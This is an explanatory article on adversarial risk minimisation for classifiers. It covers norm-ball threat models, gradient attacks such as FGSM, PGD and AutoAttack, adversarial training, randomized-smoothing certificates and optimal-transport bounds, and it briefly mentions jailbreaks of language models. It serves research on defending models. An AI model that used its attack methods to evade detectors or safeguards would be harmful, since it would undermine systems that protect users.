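# Adversarial risk minimisation and its limits when attackers are less constrained

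## Adversarial risk and the norm ball

Adversarial risk minimisation is a machine learning approach to building classifiers that stay accurate when someone tampers with their inputs. The goal is to find the classifier with the lowest expected loss when an attacker can replace each input with the nearby point that maximises the loss.

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (an image, an email, a PDF file) and returns a label. Inside a computer the input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072. Write y for the true label. A loss function puts a number on each answer, and the simplest, the 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Pairs (x, y) come from some distribution, and the risk of f is its expected loss over that distribution:

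R₀(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

With the 0/1 loss, the risk of a classifier f is the probability that it errs on a fresh example. The learner has only a sample of labelled examples, not the distribution they come from, so it cannot compute this probability. Instead, it averages the loss over the sample and picks the classifier with the lowest average from some class of candidates, such as linear rules or neural networks of a given shape. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

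A low risk means that f does well on average over natural inputs, but f can still fail right next to them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually one too small for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still introduces the subject with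 classifiers that do excellently on ordinary test data but change their answer under a small perturbation.

### The definition

Let U(x), the perturbation set, be the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. The adversarial risk of f is

R(f) = E[ sup over z in U(x) of loss(f(z), y) ]

where "sup" (supremum) means the largest value the loss reaches on U(x), or comes arbitrarily close to. Adversarial risk minimisation is the choice of the f with the lowest R(f). Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, state the problem under this name, and with the perturbation set that most of the literature uses, the norm ball:

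U(x) = { z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε }

The norm ball around x contains every point within radius ε of x. The learner replaces the expectation in the adversarial risk with an average over the training examples and keeps the supremum over the ball.

The inner part of the formula is the largest loss f incurs at any point in the ball U(x) around an input x. Under the 0/1 loss, the input counts as an error if f errs anywhere in U(x). Suppose a spam filter errs on 5 of 100 messages as they stand, and an attacker could make it err on another 20. Its risk on those messages is 0.05 and its adversarial risk is 0.25. Since x lies in its own ball, the adversarial risk R(f) is never below R₀(f), and the two are equal at radius zero. In the outer part, the learner chooses f to minimise the adversarial risk.

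The nesting also sets the order of play. The learner first commits to f. The attacker, who knows f in full, the input x and its true label y, then picks a separate z for each x. The learner knows which substitutions are possible but not which one the attacker will choose, and cannot change f afterwards. The attacker can make any change within the ball without penalty, but cannot go outside it or alter the training data. Such a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change is called a threat model.

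Giving the attacker all that knowledge is deliberately pessimistic. An attacker who knows less or searches badly can still only choose points in U(x), so the loss they cause cannot exceed the supremum. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the main argument for the definition. Earlier defences had been designed for particular attacks, whereas a small adversarial risk is a guarantee against every attack that stays within U(x), but not against any others.

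The formula also assumes that every point in U(x) keeps the label of the original x, because it compares f(z) with that label, y. We call this assumption the fixed-label convention. It is hard to object to when the change to a photograph is barely visible, but it fails when the radius is too large. In an extreme case described by Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who may move every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

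### Four ways to measure a change

"Within distance ε" has no definite meaning without a measure of distance. The literature uses four, written ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0. The table uses each to measure two changes to a 32-by-32 colour image whose values run from 0 to 1. One change shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale), and the other raises a single value from 0 to 1.

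| Measure | What it adds up | All values shifted by 8/255 | One value flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one coordinate | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance: the root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | the number of coordinates changed | 3,072 | 1 |

The faint overall shift is much the smaller change under ℓ∞ but the larger under the other three measures, and under ℓ0 it is as large as a change can be. (ℓ0 is called a norm but is not strictly one, since doubling a change leaves the count the same.) According to Pinot and colleagues, work on images mostly uses ℓ∞ or ℓ2 as a stand-in for changes that a human viewer would not notice.

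### The linear case, worked out

The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier, and much of the intuition about adversarial risk comes from this case. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the resulting score, w·x + b. For a label y = ±1, the margin is y(w·x + b). It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is how far the score can move before the prediction changes.

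An attacker who adds δ to x changes the margin by y(w·δ) and by nothing else. So the attacker wants w·δ to be as large as possible in the harmful direction, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The most that a δ of size 1 can achieve is, by definition, the dual norm of w, which gives

worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε × (dual norm of w)

Zhao derives the dual norms from Hölder's inequality. The dual norm of the weights is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attacker, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attacker, and ℓ∞ (the largest absolute weight) for an ℓ1 attacker.

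Suppose a linear classifier has weights (3, −1, 2), an input with label +1 has margin 0.5, and ε = 0.1. The ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by 0.1 and moves each against the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). This reduces the margin by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the input is misclassified. The ℓ2 attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of only 0.1. Its best perturbation is proportional to the weights with the signs reversed, roughly (−0.080, +0.027, −0.053). This reduces the margin by 0.1 × √14 ≈ 0.374, to about 0.126, so the input is still classified correctly. An ℓ1 attacker would change only the first coordinate, which reduces the margin by 0.3 and also leaves the classification correct.

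Whether the classifier is robust at this input for ε = 0.1 therefore depends on the norm. A radius of 0.1 does not allow the same perturbations in each norm. For example, the ℓ∞ ball of that radius contains the ℓ2 ball and extends beyond it at the corners. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the weight vector gives the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is 0.083 in ℓ∞, 0.134 in ℓ2 and 0.167 in ℓ1. The classifier is therefore robust at 0.1 for this input in ℓ2 and ℓ1, but not in ℓ∞, so a claim that it is "robust at 0.1" is incomplete unless it names the norm.

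The damage an ℓ∞ attacker can do also depends on the number of coordinates. Suppose a linear image classifier has 3,072 weights of 0.01 each, and the attacker has ε = 8/255. Changing one coordinate lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them lowers it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed more generally that if the weights have average magnitude m over n coordinates, the attack moves the score by εmn. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to n, while the largest change to any single pixel value stays the same. They argued that this also explains adversarial examples in neural networks, because the networks of the time behaved too much like linear functions. An earlier guess had attributed these examples to extreme non-linearity.

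The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor attack. If every value moves by 8/255 up or down at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less than the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. The attacker does better only by choosing the signs so that the contributions add up. A classifier could withstand this in high dimension if its margin also grew in proportion to n, but natural inputs line up with the weights only partly, while the attacker can line up with them perfectly. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a step that exactly reverses the score when b is zero. Each coordinate moves by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁, against the sign of its weight if the score is positive and with it if the score is negative. For a given score, this step gets smaller as more coordinates add to ‖w‖₁.

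For linear classifiers, the supremum disappears from the definition. The adversarial risk is the probability that the margin is no more than ε times the dual norm (up to how one counts ties), and minimising it is an ordinary problem with a penalty for large weights. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues did this for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, by subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from each example's margin before computing the loss. This resembles adding a weight penalty to the training objective, except that the subtraction matters less and less once the margins are large, while an added penalty keeps its full effect. They also used the formula to attack a logistic model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, the error rose to 99%. For that model the attack is the worst case, so no other attack inside the same ball could raise the error further.

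### Adversarial training

There is no such formula for a neural network. The loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks inside the ball, and finding the highest is generally infeasible. The 0/1 loss is especially hard to maximise because it is flat almost everywhere, so a search has no direction to follow. Adversarial training is the usual way around both problems. It replaces the 0/1 loss with a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is easier to optimise, and replaces the supremum with a search. The surrogate is commonly the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Mądry and colleagues used the following procedure for an ℓ∞ ball.

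1. Draw a batch of training examples, and for each x pick a random starting point z in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input z, holding the network's weights still.
3. Move every coordinate of z by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project z back onto the ball: any coordinate that has drifted more than ε from its original value returns to the limit.
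5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the network's weights to lower the loss at the final z, with y as the correct answer.
7. Go on to the next batch and search afresh, since the network has changed and the old worst points may no longer be the worst.

The attacker carries out steps 2 to 5, and the learner carries out step 6. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2, so a coordinate can move up to 14 units in a range 16 units wide. Taking a single step of size ε from x itself gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is exact for linear models and a rough approximation for others.

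Step 6 needs justification because the update treats z as fixed, although the worst point changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and z is a true maximiser, the gradient computed at z gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds here, since the networks are not differentiable everywhere and z is only the best point the search found. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, but found in experiments that the loss on attacked training examples still fell steadily.

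Their evidence that the search finds nearly the worst point is also empirical. They restarted it from 100,000 random places in the balls around a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. Because a search can miss such peaks, robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right under a specified attack, is an upper bound on the true figure. Zhao also warns in 2026 that a classifier can look robust merely because the attack was weak or the gradients were uninformative. Ruling that out requires a certificate, a proof that no point in the perturbation set changes the classifier's answer. Certificates are often conservative and may fail to confirm robustness that exists.

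### Where the definition came from

Planning for the worst case is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace their formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed judging a decision rule by its largest expected loss over the possible states of the world. Robust optimisation later applied this idea to planning with uncertain data by choosing the plan that does best when the data take their worst values within a stated set. Adversarial risk defines one such set around every input.

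Machine learning took the idea of an attacker from computer security. The earliest work dates from 2004 and concerns spam, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, which corrects the many accounts that start in 2014. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Spammers had learned to add innocent words to their messages and break up telltale ones with punctuation, and filter designers kept rebuilding their filters by hand. In the game, each side has its own costs and gains, and the adversary alters only the malicious messages. The order of moves also differs from the one above. The designer starts with a filter that doesn't account for an adversary, the adversary finds the lowest-cost disguise that gets past it, and the designer then builds a new filter that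 accounts for those disguises.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that both sides know everything about each other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied attackers who have to learn about it for themselves. They penalised changes to each feature in proportion to their size, with a separate weight for each feature, so the total penalty is a weighted ℓ1 distance.

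The hard limit on distance and the projected search both predate their use in deep learning. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had the attacker lower a classifier's suspicion score by gradient descent, projecting back any step that went beyond a maximum distance from the original sample. This is essentially the inner loop of adversarial training, but they used it to test classifiers that detect malicious PDF files and did not train on the results. They left the choice of distance measure to the application. For spam, they suggested limiting the number of words changed, which is close to an ℓ0 constraint.

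Szegedy and colleagues then found the same weakness in image networks and tried feeding adversarial examples back into training, but their search was slow. A year later, the fast gradient sign method made such training quick. Mądry and colleagues added a single min-max statement in which every attack is an attempt to solve the inner maximisation and adversarial training is an attempt to solve the outer minimisation. They set U(x) to the ℓ∞ ball and called fuller notions of visual similarity an important direction for future research. Nine years later, Zhao's monograph gives essentially the same objective, still with a norm ball. Zhao cautions that the ball makes the attacker's power explicit but is not a complete theory of what looks similar to a person.

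## The case for the norm ball

People who defend the norm ball seldom claim that real attackers stay inside it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the ball highly limited and an imperfect match for real threats. They still defend working on it, because of what it lets a researcher do and what follows when a classifier fails inside it.

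### Labels without a judge

Pinot and colleagues admit that "imperceptible" is hard to formalise. For images, they treat a small norm as a sufficient condition, meaning that each norm has some threshold below which nobody notices the change. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person but may lie far outside the ball. This doesn't contradict their condition, since they don't claim that every unnoticed change has a small norm.

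In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defends the norm ball mainly as a practical way to label test inputs. Testing a classifier on inputs from outside the dataset requires correct labels for them, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. He therefore uses the fixed-label convention, giving all the points near a known image the same label as that image. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a person could see the change. The radius should be as large as possible without changing the class, and Goodfellow would test on the whole input space if he could label it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which is critical of much of this research, also describes the ball as a mechanism for "label propagation". It adds that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and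 hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

Some norms are better than others for keeping labels fixed. Goodfellow compared handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The closest pair from different classes in ℓ2, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel, which leaves a 4 perfectly readable, had an ℓ2 size of 4.8. An ℓ2 ball big enough to include that noise could therefore also include a different digit. In ℓ∞ the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair from different classes are 0.76 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around two such digits do not overlap, although an ambiguous image could still lie inside one of them. He stresses that the choice depends on the task, and that for malware the natural perturbations are changes to the code that preserve what it does.

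### A search that a computer can run

A cautious engineer would like to know the worst loss on any input that could occur, which Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the worst-case risk:

worst-case risk = sup over all valid pairs (x, y) of loss(f(x), y)

Finding the worst-case input is infeasible in general. An exhaustive search can take time exponential in the number of coordinates, and requires knowing which inputs are valid and what their labels are, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Uesato and colleagues use adversarial risk as a tractable proxy. It restricts the search to a ball around a known input x with a known label y, with a radius small enough to keep the label constant. The search is then an ordinary optimisation problem that can be attempted with standard methods such as projected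 gradient descent.

The proxy is also a lower bound. Uesato and colleagues count only valid inputs within distance ε, so the largest loss near each x cannot exceed the largest loss anywhere, and neither can the average of those local maxima. A high adversarial risk therefore proves a high worst-case risk. A low one proves nothing about inputs far from the ones tested. (Their attacks search the whole ball, valid or not, so in practice the bound also relies on the assumption that the points they find could really occur.)

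### The minimum requirement

Adversarial risk is at least as high against an attacker who can make every substitution in U(x) and others besides, because the supremum is taken over a larger set. If a spam filter has an adversarial risk of 0.25 against small changes, it has a risk of at least 0.25 against anyone who can make those changes and more. Robustness inside the ball is therefore a minimum requirement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition, and Carlini and colleagues say it is "almost certainly the case" that a classifier without it will also fail under more realistic threat models.

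The "almost certainly" is needed because the proof works only when the set of inputs available to the attacker contains the norm ball. Someone who can upload any image file can upload the ones inside the ball, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel by 8/255. A classifier might in principle withstand the sticker and still fail against small pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that in malware detection the attacker often has no direct control over the features the classifier reads. The argument about larger sets does not cover such cases, so the minimum requirement there rests on a judgement about how classifiers tend to behave.

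Carlini and colleagues also give a reason that applies even without an attacker. Suppose a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A deliberate search for errors has a far better chance, and if a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that random inputs won't cause a failure either.

### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

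All of this assumes that the search finds the worst point, or nearly. Uesato and colleagues have a name for the risk that it misses:

obscurity = adversarial risk − risk measured with a particular attack

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value because measured adversarial risk can be too low but not too high, whereas ordinary test error is equally likely to be either.

Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with better-suited searches. Where gradients were useless, they used a method that needs only the network's outputs. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, compares the loss there with the loss at the mirror-image point, and averages many such comparisons to estimate which direction increases the loss. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image with a generative model before classifying it, fell from 75% accuracy to below 10% on CIFAR-10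 at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A denoiser that had won a competition for defences fell from 75% to zero on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at ε = 2. For the denoiser, Uesato and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together, whereas the original test had computed its attacks against the classifier alone.

Adversarial training held up against both attacks. In 2018, a network trained by the procedure of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy against the gradient attack, and only 0.2% of images withstood that attack but not the gradient-free search. The best networks tested in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) keep about 68% accuracy at the same radius.

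Carlini and colleagues conclude that a defence needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows how it works and is trying to break it. Running existing attacks at their default settings isn't enough, since people tuned those attacks against earlier defences. Slowing down the search for adversarial examples doesn't make a defence more robust either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) illustrates this with two equally robust defences, one of which takes a second to attack and the other ten.

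### Certificates from random noise

A certificate removes the dependence on the attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one for any classifier f, however large, by building a new classifier g on top of it. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, asks f for its answer, and returns the class that f gives most often over all possible draws of the noise. Let p_A be the probability of that top class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every point within ℓ2 distance

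R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32.

For two classes, the proof finds the worst case among all f that return A with probability 0.9 under noise around x. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies move by δ too. The probability of A falls most when f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It then falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the move. With σ = 0.25, a move of length 0.2 lowers the probability to about 0.68, and a move of length 0.32 lowers it to one half, where g's output might change. Because this is the worst case, no shorter move can change g's output, whatever the internal structure of f.

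The guarantee applies to g, not to f, and it shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that g classifies correctly and whose certified radius is large enough. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling and accept a small chance of error. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A, the most one can conclude at 99.9% confidence is that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of at most 0.62 when σ = 0.25.

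More noise increases the radius that can be certified for a given p_A but makes the input harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At radius 3, their best choice was σ = 1, which gave 44% ordinary accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

The certificate doesn't cover perturbations longer than R, and no proof from the same information could extend it. Cohen and colleagues show that for every such perturbation, some f with the same class probabilities would make g change its prediction. The certified set is exactly an ℓ2 ball, which matters when comparing it with other threat models. A faint shift of 8/255 in every value of a 32-by-32 colour image has an ℓ2 length more than five times the radius in the example. The largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the certified one has a radius of only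 about 1.5/255.

### A common yardstick

Others can refute a claim such as "robust in ℓ∞ at 8/255". Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. They also hold attackers to the stated threat model. If the claim is robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defence.

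Rando and colleagues argue that defences are much harder to compare without a norm ball. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed a bound that keeps the attacked image close to the original. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, have no such original. The harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so any text counts as a possible attack. Rando and colleagues also say that even the "toy" problem of defending within the ball remains largely unsolved.

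*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the common threat model for images into a public leaderboard. It fixes the radius at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and its organisers rerun the tests themselves. To keep results comparable, they exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop inside, because standard attacks are unreliable on these. They say they will relax the rules if a reliable test for such classifiers appears.

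*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classified correctly under the previous ones. Two are versions of projected gradient search that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses no gradients.

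The two gradient searches maximise different losses. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 20, 10 and 0, and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy turns these scores into probabilities, and because the top one is almost exactly 1, the gradient nearly vanishes. Dividing all the scores by ten gives the attack a usable gradient again without changing the network's answers. Croce and Hein's alternative loss subtracts the true class's score from its best rival's, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The result is the same at either scale (−10/20 and −1/2 are both −0.5), so a network cannot look robust merely because its scores are large.

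Adding more steps to an ordinary search doesn't solve this. Croce and Hein showed that a search with a fixed step size can level off well short of the worst point. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) found that the accuracy of most of its networks levelled off at around 1,000 attack steps, but this may not mean that the attack had found the worst point. When Croce and Hein ran their own attack, AutoAttack, on more than 50 published classifiers, all but two had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

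AutoAttack checks one radius at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes an error. In the linear case, this distance had an exact formula. Suppose the attack finds distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 for five images, where 0 means the network already misclassified the image. The same set of runs then gives a robust accuracy of 80% at radius zero, 60% at 0.01 and 40% at 8/255 (about 0.031). Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks, kept the smallest distance for each image, and plotted the full curve of robust accuracy against radius for 30 defences.

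Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of the defences depends on the radius. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the radius varied. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two, although only one pair swapped places beyond the standard radius. The researchers also tested their largest ensemble on 13 defences they had not used to design their method. On ten of these, it came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known ℓ∞ curve. At the standard ℓ∞ radius, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. Their attacks all rely on gradients, so they warn that the method misjudges defences that hide gradients.

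Scionis and colleagues also propose rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries (passes through the network) already lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve further, so it ranks below the older one under their attacks. But both curves are upper bounds on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, and a better attack on the older defence could reverse the ranking. Ruling that out would require a certified accuracy for the older defence that is higher than the new one's accuracy under attack.

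## What is proved about the best classifier under a norm ball

Attacks and certificates apply to one classifier at a time. If a network keeps 68% accuracy under attack, you can't tell from them how much of the remaining 32% a better classifier could recover. Some of that error may be unavoidable for any classifier, because the attacker can make inputs from different classes look identical. For two-class problems, an exact formula gives the unavoidable error.

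### The lowest achievable risk

Suppose the two classes are equally likely. If an input from one class is no more than 2ε from an input from the other, an attacker who can move each by up to ε can move both to their midpoint. The classifier must then give both the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such a pair "adversarially indistinguishable". Forming as many of these pairs as possible, using each input only once, therefore gives the unavoidable error.

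Suppose the − inputs lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the + inputs at 1.5, 2 and 9, and ε = 0.5. Two pairs are close enough, (1, 1.5) and (1, 2), but both use the input at 1, so only one of them can count. Any classifier must therefore fail on at least one of the six inputs, which makes the adversarial risk at least 1/6. A classifier that answers + from 1 to 3 and above 7, and − everywhere else, fails only on the − input at 1, so its adversarial risk is exactly 1/6.

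With distributions in place of finite lists, a pairing is a way of drawing a − input and a + input together such that each, taken alone, still follows its own class distribution. Let D be the least probability, over all such pairings, that the two inputs lie more than 2ε apart. Then

lowest adversarial risk = ½(1 − D)

In the example, D is 2/3. At ε = 0 only identical inputs can be paired, and the formula gives the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier can achieve without an attacker. D is also an optimal transport cost, the least cost of moving one distribution onto the other when moves of up to 2ε cost 0 and longer moves cost 1 per unit of probability.

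The pairing argument proves only that the risk cannot be lower than ½(1 − D). Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a short proof that classifiers can get down to it. The idea is to choose a set S and answer + everywhere within ε of S. Every + input in S is then safe, and a − input is in danger only if it lies within 2ε of S. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

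½(1 − [P₊(S) − P₋(within 2ε of S)])

where P₊ and P₋ are probabilities under the two classes. Strassen's theorem, a classical result on pairings, states that the largest value of the bracket over all closed sets S is exactly D. Bhagoji and colleagues had proved the formula earlier by a different route. They note that for finite datasets it is essentially a known theorem about matchings in graphs, so a standard matching algorithm can compute D.

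The formula also implies that adversarial risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. If every − input can be paired with a + input within 2ε, D is zero and no classifier does better than a coin flip. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends the formula to classes of unequal frequency.

This is harder to apply to real images. Bhagoji and colleagues found that samples from two CIFAR-10 classes were so well separated in ℓ∞ that the lower bound was uninformative. A matching computed on a sample bounds the error on that sample only, and a few thousand points in 3,072 dimensions can lie far apart even when the distributions behind them overlap. The result therefore does not show that a nearly perfect robust classifier exists and that today's networks fall short of it.

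### Worked examples with bell curves

Let the − inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and the + inputs one with mean 1 and variance 1. For ε below 1, the attacker's best plan is to shift every − input to the right by ε and every + input to the left by ε. The classifier then faces two bell curves with means ±(1 − ε). The best it can do is to split them at 0, which gives

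lowest adversarial risk = Φ(−(1 − ε))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

| ε | D | Lowest adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of splitting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.691 |

At ε = 1, moving each − input by 2 turns the − curve into the + curve, so every input has a partner and D is zero. Beyond that radius, a classifier that always outputs + does better than the split at 0.

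Up to ε = 1, the classifier that is best without an attacker is also best under attack, but this is special to the example. Pydi and Jog also solve the case of two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads, where the best classifier assigns everything far from the mean to the wider class. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary without an attacker lies 1.36 from the mean. At ε = 0.5 it moves out to 2.35, and the lowest risk rises from 0.339 to 0.455.

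Bhagoji and colleagues show that when two Gaussian classes have the same covariance, a linear classifier is always optimal, but in higher dimensions its weights may depend on ε. Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift each one by up to ε. If a coordinate has class means ±m with m greater than ε, its optimal weight is the same as if the means were ±(m − ε) and there were no attacker. If m is ε or less, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes in that coordinate.

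Suppose the data have one strong coordinate with means ±1 and 100 weak ones with means ±0.2. Without an attacker, the best classifier uses all 101 and errs 1.3% of the time, but its adversarial risk at ε = 0.2 is 36%. The best classifier at that radius uses only the strong coordinate, which lowers the adversarial risk to 21% but raises the ordinary risk to 16%. No classifier minimises both risks here, however much data the learner has. The weak coordinates are informative together, but they are worthless at that radius because each is small enough for the attacker to cancel.

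### Whether a best classifier exists

Without an attacker, the best classifier returns the more probable label at each input. This doesn't work under attack, because the label at a point z affects the outcome for every input within ε of z. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) explain in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* that one therefore cannot minimise the adversarial risk point by point. This means it is not obvious that a best classifier exists, since the risk of a sequence of ever better classifiers might approach a limit that no classifier reaches.

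Several proofs show that a best classifier exists under mild conditions. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues covers perturbation sets that are closed and change with x in a sufficiently regular way, as closed norm balls do. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove existence for open balls, which leave out the points at distance exactly ε. These results let the classifier be almost any division of the input space into two regions, so a neural network of a given size may be unable to represent the best one. Even if the network can represent it, training may not find it.

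Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that minimisers exist for surrogate losses, provided that scores may be infinite. They show that some attacks are the strongest possible against every classifier that minimises the adversarial surrogate risk. They suggest this might explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, but this is a conjecture about real networks, which need not minimise that risk.

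The definition of adversarial risk has a technical gap. Only measurable sets have probabilities, and these are usually taken to be the Borel sets, which are built from simple shapes using complements and countable unions. If a classifier answers + on a region A, its adversarial risk depends on the probability that a − input lies within ε of A. The points within ε of A form a union of balls, one for each point of A, and usually uncountably many. Pydi and Jog show that this union may not be Borel even when A is, so its probability may be undefined.

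Using open balls removes the problem, because any union of open sets is open. Frank and Niles-Weed keep closed balls but use a larger family of measurable sets, and prove that taking the supremum over a ball never leads outside that family. A third option is to count every point whose distance from A is at most ε. This always gives a closed set but can include points from which the attacker cannot reach A. If A is the open interval (0, 1) and ε = 0.5, the point −0.5 is at distance 0.5 from A, but an attacker starting there can get only as far as 0, which is not in A. These details don't affect practical work, but Pydi and Jog say that neglecting them has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

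### A penalty on the decision boundary

Adversarial risk exceeds ordinary risk by the probability of an input that the classifier gets right but that the attacker can move across the decision boundary. For the spam filter with an adversarial risk of 0.25, this extra probability is 0.20. Bungert and colleagues write the relation as

adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε × perimeter

where the perimeter is the extra probability divided by ε.

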